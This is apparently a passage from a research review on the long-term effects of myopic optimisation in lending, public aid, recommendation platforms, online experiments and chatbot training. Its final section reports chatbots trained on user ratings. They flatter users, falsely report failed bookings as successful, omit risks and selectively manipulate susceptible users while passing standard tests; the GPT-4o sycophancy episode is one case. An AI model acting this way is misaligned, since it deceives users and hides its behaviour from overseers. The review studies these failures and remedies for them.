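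Yin and colleagues also gave the algorithms the goal of equalising qualification rates between groups instead of acceptance rates. A myopic policy cannot pursue this goal. Today's decisions don't change how many people are qualified today, so the disparity is the same for every classifier, and adding it to the immediate objective doesn't affect which classifier is chosen. Both dynamics-aware algorithms learned to bring the groups' qualification rates together, and R-TD3 did so with the lower average loss.

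R-TD3 was not clearly better than the baselines in one version of the Adult experiment, where the loss also rewarded correct rejections, with a weight of 0.8. Under this loss, the best immediate policy rejects anyone whose chance of being qualified is below 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. That policy is already selective, so there may be less to gain from looking ahead. With the same loss, R-TD3 still generally reached higher qualification rates than the baselines in the synthetic environment.

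The algorithms also needed a great deal of data to learn. R-TD3 trained for 200,000 steps, which would take more than 16,000 years at one round of lending a month. The features for L-UCBFair came from 100,000 data points collected under a random policy. Any practical use would therefore need a good simulator or a much faster way to learn. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating the methods would require deploying them on real populations, which may raise practical and ethical problems, and that the people affected may not accept worse decisions now in exchange for later benefits.

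### When the policy changes who applies

Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator, Eutopia, in which the groups' application rates change, whereas in the models so far a rejected person remains among the applicants. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with initial wealth based on the Adult data. Borrowers become wealthier if they repay, and their wealth stays the same if they default. People apply more often if their group is wealthier than average or has recently received more loans. A group that starts ahead therefore tends to apply more, borrow more and move further ahead, even if the lender treats all applications alike.

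Palit and colleagues compare two learning agents. Both are trained to maximise profit with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so neither is strictly myopic. The standard agent's training treats the population as fixed, whereas the performative agent's gradient also includes the population's response to its policy. The performative agent calculates this response using a simplified copy of the simulator's dynamics, which a real lender would not have.

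Each agent has either no fairness goal or one of six. Three of the goals concern outcomes, measured by each group's average wealth, and three concern opportunity, measured by the share of each group's creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. The table shows the gap in average wealth, in thousands of dollars, after 3,000 episodes of 200 steps, with the standard deviation across ten runs. The gap starts at 13.2.

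| Fairness goal added to profit | Standard agent | Performative agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,137.6 ± 125.1 | 1,181.2 ± 110.0 |
| Outcome: reduce the gap between groups | 745.0 ± 1,288.3 | 46.5 ± 82.1 |
| Outcome: help the worse-off group | 3,190.0 ± 68.9 | 3,081.9 ± 26.5 |
| Outcome: raise the total | 3,169.8 ± 82.5 | 1,956.0 ± 1,012.6 |
| Opportunity: reduce the gap between groups | 3,154.8 ± 103.9 | 1,086.8 ± 332.2 |
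| Opportunity: help the worse-off group | 3,177.3 ± 55.4 | 207.9 ± 1,328.7 |
| Opportunity: raise the total | 3,115.9 ± 136.1 | 535.2 ± 1,187.0 |

D'Amour and colleagues found long-term harm from equalising opportunity but not from maximising profit. In Eutopia, the performative agent leaves a gap of about 1,087 when it equalises opportunity and 1,181 when it only maximises profit. The two results are similar because the agent soon learns to approve creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates. The weight on its fairness goal then falls almost to zero, so it behaves like a profit-maximising agent.

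Equal approval rates do not help people who have stopped applying. Men start out wealthier and so apply more often. Under the opportunity goal that penalises the gap, men have made four times as many applications as women by the end and received four times as many loans. D'Amour and colleagues used a fixed applicant pool, so this kind of harm could not occur. Changing application rates can widen the gap under either agent, because neither agent's objective directly counts people who do not apply.

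"Harm" also means different things in these studies. Liu and colleagues count a policy as actively harmful if it lowers a group's average score. In Eutopia nobody's wealth ever falls, so no policy could be actively harmful in that sense. The profit-maximising agent is harmful there because it lets one group grow much faster than the other.

Only the goal of reducing the wealth gap continues to have an effect throughout the run, because the difference in application rates keeps reopening the gap. Under this goal, nearly everyone gets a loan at some point, whereas 15 to 26% of each group never get one under the opportunity goals. The gap grows from 13.2 to 46.5, but women's average wealth rises by about 740, so the final gap is small relative to both groups' gains.

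The comparison between the two agents is less clear than it looks in the table. The 46.5 comes from a performative agent with a fixed fairness weight, whereas the standard agent adjusted its weight during the run. With an adjustable weight, the performative agent's gap was 71.9. This average is also much smaller than the gaps in some single runs, because runs that end with men ahead partly cancel runs that end with women ahead. The average gap regardless of which group is ahead is 252, and it rises to 1,201 when the population responds twice as strongly to lending.

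Palit and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm that ignores the performative response. When trained to reduce the wealth gap, it left a gap of only 8 and earned about 7% more than the performative agent with the fixed weight. They do not use it as their main comparison because it settled on nearly the same cutoff under most of the goals, so its fairness objective had little effect. Its loans also went mostly to the wealthier members of each group. Even so, the result contradicts a general claim that a lender must model the response to keep the gap small.

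Looking ahead was also not necessary for high profits. The most profitable policy in the study was a fixed, myopic rule that used each applicant's true default risk to approve every loan with a positive expected profit. It earned about 20% more than the performative agent that maximised profit alone, although no real lender has such complete information. The rule left a wealth gap of 1,517.

### Aid that prevents later losses

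A public agency that distributes aid can face a similar conflict between immediate and later benefits. In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) study people whose welfare declines at random unless the agency steps in. A *utilitarian* policy gives aid where it produces the largest immediate gain in welfare. A *Rawlsian* policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls, helps those in greatest need. Wu and colleagues characterise the conditions under which the Rawlsian policy can lead to higher welfare in the long run, even if the utilitarian policy is better at first. This contradicts the usual assumption that a Rawlsian policy must lower average welfare.

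A small example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. An agency can protect one of two households in each round. The poorer household starts with a welfare of 4, which can fall to 3 and then to 0. The better-off household starts with a welfare of 10, which can fall to 8 but no further. In each round, an unprotected household that can still fall has a 10% chance of dropping one stage.

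The Rawlsian policy always protects the poorer household. The utilitarian policy first protects the better-off household, because it could lose 2 while the poorer one could lose only 1. Once the poorer household has fallen to 3, its next loss would be 3, so the policy switches to protecting it, and the better-off household eventually falls to 8. Total welfare ends at 3 + 8 = 11 under the utilitarian policy and 4 + 8 = 12 under the Rawlsian policy.

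| Expected total welfare after round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian policy | 13.90 | 13.43 | 12.82 | 11.91 | 11.07 |
| Rawlsian policy | 13.80 | 13.18 | 12.70 | 12.24 | 12.01 |

After t rounds, the Rawlsian policy has the higher expected welfare if

1 − 0.9ᵗ > 0.2t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹.

This first holds at t = 13. If the agency adds up welfare over all rounds, the Rawlsian policy takes until round 22 to make up for its early disadvantage. An evaluation after a year of monthly rounds would therefore favour the utilitarian policy on either measure.

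The reversal depends on the size of the losses. Let a₁ and a₂ be the poorer household's two possible losses, and b the better-off household's only one. The utilitarian policy is ahead at first and falls behind later if

a₁ < b < a₁ + a₂.

If the better-off household stood to lose more than a₁ + a₂, the utilitarian policy would protect it permanently, and total welfare would remain higher than under the Rawlsian policy. The Rawlsian policy uses no forecast in either case. It does well in the example because the household with the lowest welfare now also has the most to lose later.

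## Recommendation platforms with changing audiences and suppliers

A recommendation platform depends on viewers and on the suppliers who make what they watch. Each group reacts to the other, and the platform's policy affects both.

A myopic platform shows each viewer the best item available now. If most viewers slightly prefer one kind of supplier, that kind gets nearly all the exposure. Suppliers nobody sees stop posting, which leaves less choice for the viewers who liked them. Some of those viewers leave, and the remaining suppliers have a smaller audience.

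The number of suppliers matters because the platform can pick the best of what they offer. Suppose each supplier offers one item, whose appeal is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of n items then has an average appeal of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one item, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for 20. A second supplier raises the average by 0.17, but a twenty-first raises it by only 0.002. A platform that gives all its exposure to one large category therefore supports suppliers in the category where an extra supplier improves the best item least.

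### A model with two populations

In *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025), Kiyohara, Yao and Dean let both the audience and the supplier populations grow and shrink. Earlier models usually held one side fixed. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, let dissatisfied users leave a service but kept the supply side fixed.

The model has K groups of viewers and L groups of suppliers, with vₖ viewers in group k and pₗ suppliers in group l. The platform's policy π gives supplier group l a share πₖₗ of the recommendations that viewer group k receives. Two quantities follow from it:

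satisfaction of viewer group k: sₖ = Σ πₖₗ qₖₗ, summed over supplier groups

exposure of supplier group l: eₗ = Σ πₖₗ vₖ, summed over viewer groups.

Here qₖₗ is the appeal of group l's content to group k, and it has two parts:

qₖₗ = bₖₗ + fₖₗ(pₗ).

The base appeal bₖₗ reflects how well the content suits the viewers' tastes, which stay fixed in this model even though real recommendations may change them. The *population effect* fₖₗ rises with the number of suppliers. Satisfaction and exposure then determine the next populations:

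vₖ′ = (1 − η)vₖ + η Vₖ(sₖ)

pₗ′ = (1 − η)pₗ + η Pₗ(eₗ).

Vₖ(sₖ) is the number of viewers that satisfaction sₖ can sustain, and Pₗ(eₗ) is the number of suppliers that exposure eₗ can sustain. Both functions are increasing. In every round, each population moves a fraction η of the way from its current size to its sustainable size, as in the lag that Brown and colleagues describe, and η can differ between groups. The platform aims to maximise total viewer welfare, W = Σ vₖsₖ.

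If the populations react slowly enough, they settle at an equilibrium, but there may be several. Kiyohara and colleagues give an example with one group on each side, so the platform has no choice to make. The viewers and suppliers can settle at about 3% and 6% of their maximum numbers or at 97% and 94%, and there is a third equilibrium at 50% each. A new platform could fail or thrive under the same policy, depending on how many people it starts with.

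They also argue that spreading exposure evenly can rule out equilibria with a few winners and many losers. The argument relies on a condition that is supposed to guarantee stability, but in their own example the equilibrium at 50% meets the condition and is unstable. With η = 0.1, a small rise in both populations grows by about 7% a round and carries them towards the upper equilibrium. Support for spreading exposure therefore has to come from the shape of the population effects and from simulations.

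### Policy regret and population regret

Kiyohara and colleagues compare a platform's welfare with that of the best fixed policy, and call the average shortfall *regret*. The comparison in each round involves four amounts:

- W*, the welfare of the best fixed policy with the populations that it has produced,
- M*, the highest immediate welfare that any policy could get from those same populations,
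- M, the highest immediate welfare that any policy could get from the platform's actual populations, and
- W, the welfare that the platform actually gets.

The shortfall is then

W* − W = (M* − M) + (M − W) − (M* − W*).

M* − M is the *population regret*, the welfare lost by having worse populations to match. M − W is the *policy regret*, the welfare lost by not choosing the best match now. The last bracket is the immediate welfare lost under the best fixed policy, which the platform cannot change.

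A myopic policy always chooses the best immediate match, so M = W and its policy regret is zero. It does not account for population regret because today's choice does not change today's populations. Yin and colleagues' myopic baselines could not equalise qualification rates for the same reason.

### When the myopic policy is best

Theorem 3 in the paper, on when myopia is optimal, assumes that V, P and f are linear and that the population effect is the same for every supplier group. It covers policies that recommend the supplier group with the highest base appeal with probability 1 − ε and choose a group at random with probability ε. Long-run welfare falls as ε rises, so the fully myopic policy (ε = 0) is the best of these.

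An extra supplier adds the same amount of appeal in every supplier group, however many suppliers the group already has. With one group of viewers, a platform that sends everybody to the supplier group with the highest base appeal therefore also gets the largest possible population effect.

With several groups of viewers, the theorem shows only that welfare lies between two bounds that both fall as ε rises, and it considers only policies that mix the myopic choice with a random one. A small example contradicts Kiyohara and colleagues' conclusion that the myopic policy is always optimal under these assumptions. Suppose supplier group A has a base appeal of 1 to the first viewer group and 0.9 to the second, and supplier group B has the reverse. Each viewer group's target equals its satisfaction, each supplier group's target equals its exposure, and each unit of suppliers adds 0.2 to its group's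 appeal.

| Policy | Satisfaction of first group | Satisfaction of second group | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: first group gets A, second gets B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| Both groups get A | 1.63 | 1.53 | 5.02 |

Here the platform does better by concentrating exposure more than the myopic policy does, because A's suppliers can then serve the whole audience. Spreading exposure works better when each extra supplier adds less appeal than the last, as in the best-of-n example. Whether the myopic policy concentrates exposure too much or too little therefore depends on how appeal grows with the number of suppliers.

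Myopic optimisation can also fail with a single group of viewers if the population effects differ between supplier groups. In the paper's example, group A has an appeal of 1 however many suppliers it has, while group B's appeal starts at 0.9 and grows with the number of its suppliers, p. If we again set each target equal to satisfaction or exposure, B's appeal is 0.9 + 0.4p. The two groups are equally appealing at p = 0.25, and above that B is the better choice even immediately.

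Let x be the share of recommendations that go to B. In the long run, p = xv and v = s, so satisfaction solves s = 1 − 0.1x + 0.4x²s, and welfare is

W = s² = ((1 − 0.1x)/(1 − 0.4x²))².

| Share of recommendations for B | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run welfare | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.25 |

A myopic platform that starts with no suppliers in B never recommends it, and its welfare stays at 1. It has no policy regret, but its population regret is eventually 1.25 per round. If the platform switched everybody to B with η = 0.1, welfare would be 0.90 in the first round, pass 1 in the fifth and approach 2.25.

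Giving B 10% of recommendations slightly lowers welfare even in the long run, because B never attracts enough suppliers to catch up with A. Long-run welfare rises only if the platform gives B more than a quarter of its recommendations, so a cautious platform that tries a smaller share would not discover the benefit.

### Two experiments with simulated populations

To reduce population regret, Kiyohara and colleagues propose a *look-ahead policy*. For each possible policy, the platform calculates the populations that the resulting satisfaction and exposure would sustain, then the welfare that the best match would produce with those populations. It uses the policy with the highest projected welfare.

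In the crossover example, the platform starts with one unit of viewers and no suppliers in B. Recommending only B gives satisfaction of 0.9 and exposure of 1, so the platform projects 0.9 units of viewers and an appeal of 1.3 for B. The projected welfare is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, compared with 1 for staying with A, so the look-ahead policy switches to B. A platform can also mix the two policies, with weight β on the look-ahead policy and 1 − β on the myopic one.

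The first experiment used synthetic data, with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of suppliers. Randomly generated features determined which content suited which viewers, and the benefit of additional suppliers levelled off as their numbers grew. Kiyohara and colleagues ran each policy for 200 steps and gave the look-ahead policy the true equations. It achieved higher welfare than the myopic policy, under which the number of suppliers fell. The paper's opening simulation used the same set-up with small starting populations, and there the myopic policy did worse than choosing suppliers at random. Random choice kept the most suppliers, but the look-ahead policy had higher welfare because it also took viewers' tastes into account.

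The second experiment used KuaiRec, a dataset that records how much of each video a viewer watched for nearly every combination of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. Kiyohara and colleagues treated each video as a supplier and again formed 20 groups of viewers and 20 of suppliers. They measured the population effect by adding a group's videos in random order and recording how much the best available video improved. The platform had to estimate the equations from its own records, starting with ten steps of partly random recommendations.

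In this experiment, the myopic policy beat random choice, and the look-ahead policy was about level with it. All the mixtures did well, and the one with β = 0.6 did best. The myopic policy had some population regret, and the look-ahead policy had some policy regret. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to the population effects. In the synthetic data, the benefit of additional suppliers levelled off at around 100 per group, so a platform gained more by building up many groups.

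Viewers' tastes and the benefit of having more videos came from KuaiRec data, but the equations for how viewers and suppliers join and leave were assumed, and were the same as in the synthetic experiment. Neither experiment therefore shows how strongly real suppliers react to exposure.

### When users choose whether to take part

The supplier side is not necessary for a myopic platform to damage itself. In *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (2024), Raab, Boczar and colleagues study a firm whose potential users take part only if the service is good enough for their group. In one of their examples, the firm can give two groups any benefits a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1, and the share of a group that takes part is

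1/(1 + e^(−20(benefit − 0.62))).

Participation therefore rises from almost nobody to almost everybody over a narrow range of benefit around 0.62. The firm aims to maximise total benefit weighted by participation. The table shows a firm that starts by slightly favouring the first group and then repeatedly chooses the best benefits for its current users.

| | Benefits | First group taking part | Second group taking part | Total |
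|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 and 0.66 | 93% | 70% | 1.16 |
| After one update | 0.80 and 0.60 | 97% | 40% | 1.02 |
| After two updates | 0.93 and 0.38 | 100% | 1% | 0.93 |
| Eventually | 1.00 and 0.00 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Best policy | 0.71 and 0.71 | 85% | 85% | 1.20 |

At the first update, the firm expects its total to rise from 1.159 to 1.162 because it assumes the same people will keep taking part. Instead, the total falls to 1.02. In the earlier example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the smaller group also dwindled away, but the total number of users more than doubled. Here the firm loses too, so it would have a selfish reason to take participants' responses into account.

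Raab and colleagues also consider a firm that must keep the groups' participation rates similar. As with equal qualification rates, the firm cannot pursue this goal with a myopic policy. Their algorithm makes small random changes to the policy to estimate how participation responds. They prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to a policy that meets the requirement and is at least locally optimal. They report that myopic updates fail in semi-synthetic examples based on US census data and film preferences.

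### Ads that teach people to ignore ads

Field experiments have measured how Google search users slowly change their response to ads. People who see many poor ads become less likely to click on any ad, which researchers call *ads blindness*. The opposite change, after people see good ads, is *ads sightedness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated these learned changes from the immediate effect of changing the ads.

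An ordinary *A/B test* gives the existing system A to one random group of users and a new system B to another. If the test runs for months, the difference between the groups combines the immediate effect of B changing what people see with the slower effect of B changing how they react to it. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

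Their first design adds a *post-period* after the test, in which both groups get the same system. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw during the test. But the measurement comes only at the end, often after several months.

The second design gives results while the test is running. Google usually identified users by *cookies*, small files that a website stores in a browser. One set of cookies gets B every day. A second set also gets B, but Google draws it afresh each day from a large pool that otherwise gets A. On any given day, both sets see the same kind of ads but have different histories. A made-up example shows what the comparison isolates:

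| Group | System today | System in earlier months | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | A | A | 100 |
| Drawn afresh today | B | A | 110 |
| Same users every day | B | B | 97 |

B immediately raises revenue by 10%. Comparing the two groups that see B today shows that learning has reduced revenue by 12%, so the overall effect is a 3% loss. A one-week test would have shown roughly the 10% gain.

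Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind their summary, concludes that users changed their clicking because of the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. This finding also helps answer the objection that the results might only reflect which cookies survive for months, since ad quality should not predict cookie survival.

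The researchers used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short tests. They had very few data points for the model because each one took a study of about three months. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

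*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a study from Microsoft, describes this approach as the method then used in industry and proposes an alternative that checks for changes in the measured effect during an ordinary test. The alternative can detect learning even in short tests but may misidentify a seasonal change as learning.

Learning can also continue well beyond the first few months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an ad experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. The paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to produce half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the response is exponential, a one-week test would show about 15% of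 the eventual effect.

### Ranking changes whose effects reverse

An effect that merely grows may not change the company's decision, but one that changes sign usually will. Sigerson and colleagues describe two such cases in detail:

| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some measures of content quality for a random group of users | Higher activity after one month, with about 0.4% more items viewed | Lower activity after two years |
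| YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style" | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |

At Facebook, the largest effects came from removing the measures that penalised clickbait and pages full of ads. A one-month test would have supported removing them, and a three-week test at YouTube would have supported keeping the trashy videos near the top. The results were published in 2025 and 2026, but Facebook's one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal document, so that experiment dates from 2019 or earlier.

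Facebook also saw an early effect reverse when it began sending users only the most relevant notifications. Users spent less time on the platform at first, but after a year they spent more time than a comparison group.

Most workshop participants thought that reversals were rare and that published examples made them look more common than they are. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. The participants expected reversals mainly in changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and some pricing tests.

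This is good evidence that a short test usually gets the direction right, but it is weaker evidence about slow responses. The Netflix comparison stopped at two months, while Facebook's later result came after two years. Companies also tend to end tests with large early losses, so a change that starts badly may be dropped before its results can improve. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so even a 5% rate of wrong decisions would mean at least 500 mistakes a year.

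A temporary ranking change can have lasting effects if the recommender learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

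Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more. This effect ran against the campaign's purpose from the first week, so it was not a reversal that developed over time.

A platform can also rank directly for later engagement. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a test in which Spotify ranked podcasts by an estimate of Q, the value of an action including its future rewards. In the eighth week, users who were shown this ranking spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts. According to the paper, simple early measures might severely underestimate such gains.

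### Why tests on viewers miss the suppliers

These experiments assigned users to different versions at random, so they provide little evidence about whether suppliers leave. Because both groups choose from the same catalogue, a new ranking that drives suppliers away removes them for both groups, and the difference between the groups does not show the loss. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users cannot capture how advertisers and publishers are affected or how they react.

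Running the test for longer does not solve this. In the crossover example, suppose the platform recommends only B to 10% of viewers and only A to the rest. B's suppliers then have about a tenth of the audience, and the test group's satisfaction settles at 0.9/(1 − 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.94, compared with 1 for other viewers. If everybody received B, satisfaction would be 1.5. For B to come out ahead, the test would have to include more than 25% of viewers, or switch to B a whole region or category whose suppliers depend mainly on the viewers in the test.

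## Language models trained on immediate approval

A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained first to predict text and then to give replies that people rate highly. In the usual form of the second stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF),

1. the model writes two replies to the same message,
2. a person chooses the better one,
3. a second model, the *preference model*, learns to predict such choices, and
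4. the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

Developers can also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now add other signals, such as examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

People usually rate a reply or a conversation before they find out whether the advice was any good. The rating therefore depends on what they expect to happen, and the reply can change what they expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem with two values. Let U be the benefit that the user eventually gets, which depends on the state of the world and on what she does after the conversation. Then

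foresight value = E[U], with the state drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with the state drawn from an estimate that the reply cannot influence.

An immediate rating reflects how much the user expects a reply to help her (its foresight value), so a reply can earn a higher rating either by helping her more or by making her too hopeful. Training makes both kinds of reply more common. If people like to hear that they are right, the chatbot learns to flatter them. It can also learn to claim that failed tasks succeeded when users can't check, and to leave out drawbacks that users will discover only later.

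Some of this approval is *premature*. A traveller may give a thumbs-up to a message confirming her flight, but she would withdraw it if she found out at the airport that she had no booking. Other approval is *misplaced*, and waiting does not correct it. A man who started a quarrel may still be grateful a year later to a chatbot that told him he was right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists both short-sightedness and a liking for validation among the reasons users' feedback can mislead.

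### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together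 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.1 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.4 points lower on the new one. The honest reply has the higher total if the new signal has 15% of the weight, but the flattering reply does if it has 30%.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

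| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

The A/B test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the new reward signal did, along with their preferences and usage patterns. It was therefore poorly suited to finding a fault that users liked. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

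OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release. In the first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure this. Both accounts were the company's own early assessments. They do not show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

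### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues studied this kind of training in 2024, using language models to simulate users and rate a chatbot's replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, they trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

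| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Report a successful booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience at first | Leave out the risks |
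| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of it in most settings. No conversation had more than two turns, so the chatbot did not need a long-term plan to mislead anyone.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a more realistic mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while replying appropriately to nearly everyone else.

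Suppose a harmful reply gains g in ratings from a susceptible user and loses l with any other user. If the chatbot could not tell them apart, harmful replies would raise its average rating only if

0.02g > 0.98l,

which requires g to be more than 49 times l. If it can tell them apart, harmful replies to susceptible users raise the average whenever g is positive, however rare such users are. In the experiment, the users' background information gave enough clues. Paid raters offer some protection against such targeting because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

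Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A company that checked average user satisfaction would not find the problem either, because the harmful replies raise the average.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and no real people took part. The experiment shows that misleading ratings can undo a small model's safety training, but not how many people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. These models are old and small by current standards, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different kinds of study.

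### Flattery in newer models

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, the models also endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did.

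These results show that sycophancy was common in the models of 2025, but they don't show that training on ratings caused it. Williams and colleagues note that a model may also learn some sycophancy from its pretraining text.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person at fault and read a chatbot's reply. In the other, 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with people whose chatbot disapproved of their actions. The first two rows use seven-point scales.

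| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering chatbot thus earned better ratings while making people less willing to apologise or change. However, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and a neutral chatbot might have given results in between. Participants also answered immediately after the conversation, so the experiment measured their intentions and not what they later did. The journal *Science* had published the study by March 2026 (Gülen, 2026).

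Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and another Claude model classified the conversations. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Milder problems were more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

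In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training directly on these ratings could therefore make the harmful patterns more common. The share of such conversations in the rated set also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, though the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

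The examples include both premature and misplaced approval. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, feeling that the words were not their own. Others believed they were victims of a conspiracy and treated each confirmation from Claude as further proof. If asked a month later, this second group might have given an even more favourable rating.

### Ratings collected after the outcome

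Liang and colleagues propose to correct premature approval by showing raters the outcome of a response before they rate it. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, uses a language model to simulate the outcome.

In the main test, a chatbot helped shoppers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the shopper, who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After asking questions and deciding whether to buy, the simulated shopper compared two conversations and chose the better one. In the ordinary version, it compared them without learning whether the purchase met the requirement, while in the hindsight version it learned this first.

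Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's actual benefit separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while actual benefit fell below zero. When they used hindsight ratings instead, both rose.

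They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings at the end of the conversation would have found the two chatbots about equally good, because the difference appeared only once people learned what they had bought.

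The simulated outcome can be somewhat inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper. The chatbot therefore cannot improve its rating by giving the shopper false expectations. A poor simulation could still lead to high ratings for bad advice, though, and the effects of leaving a job or a marriage are much harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K resolution. The study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so they could not lower their rating of a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

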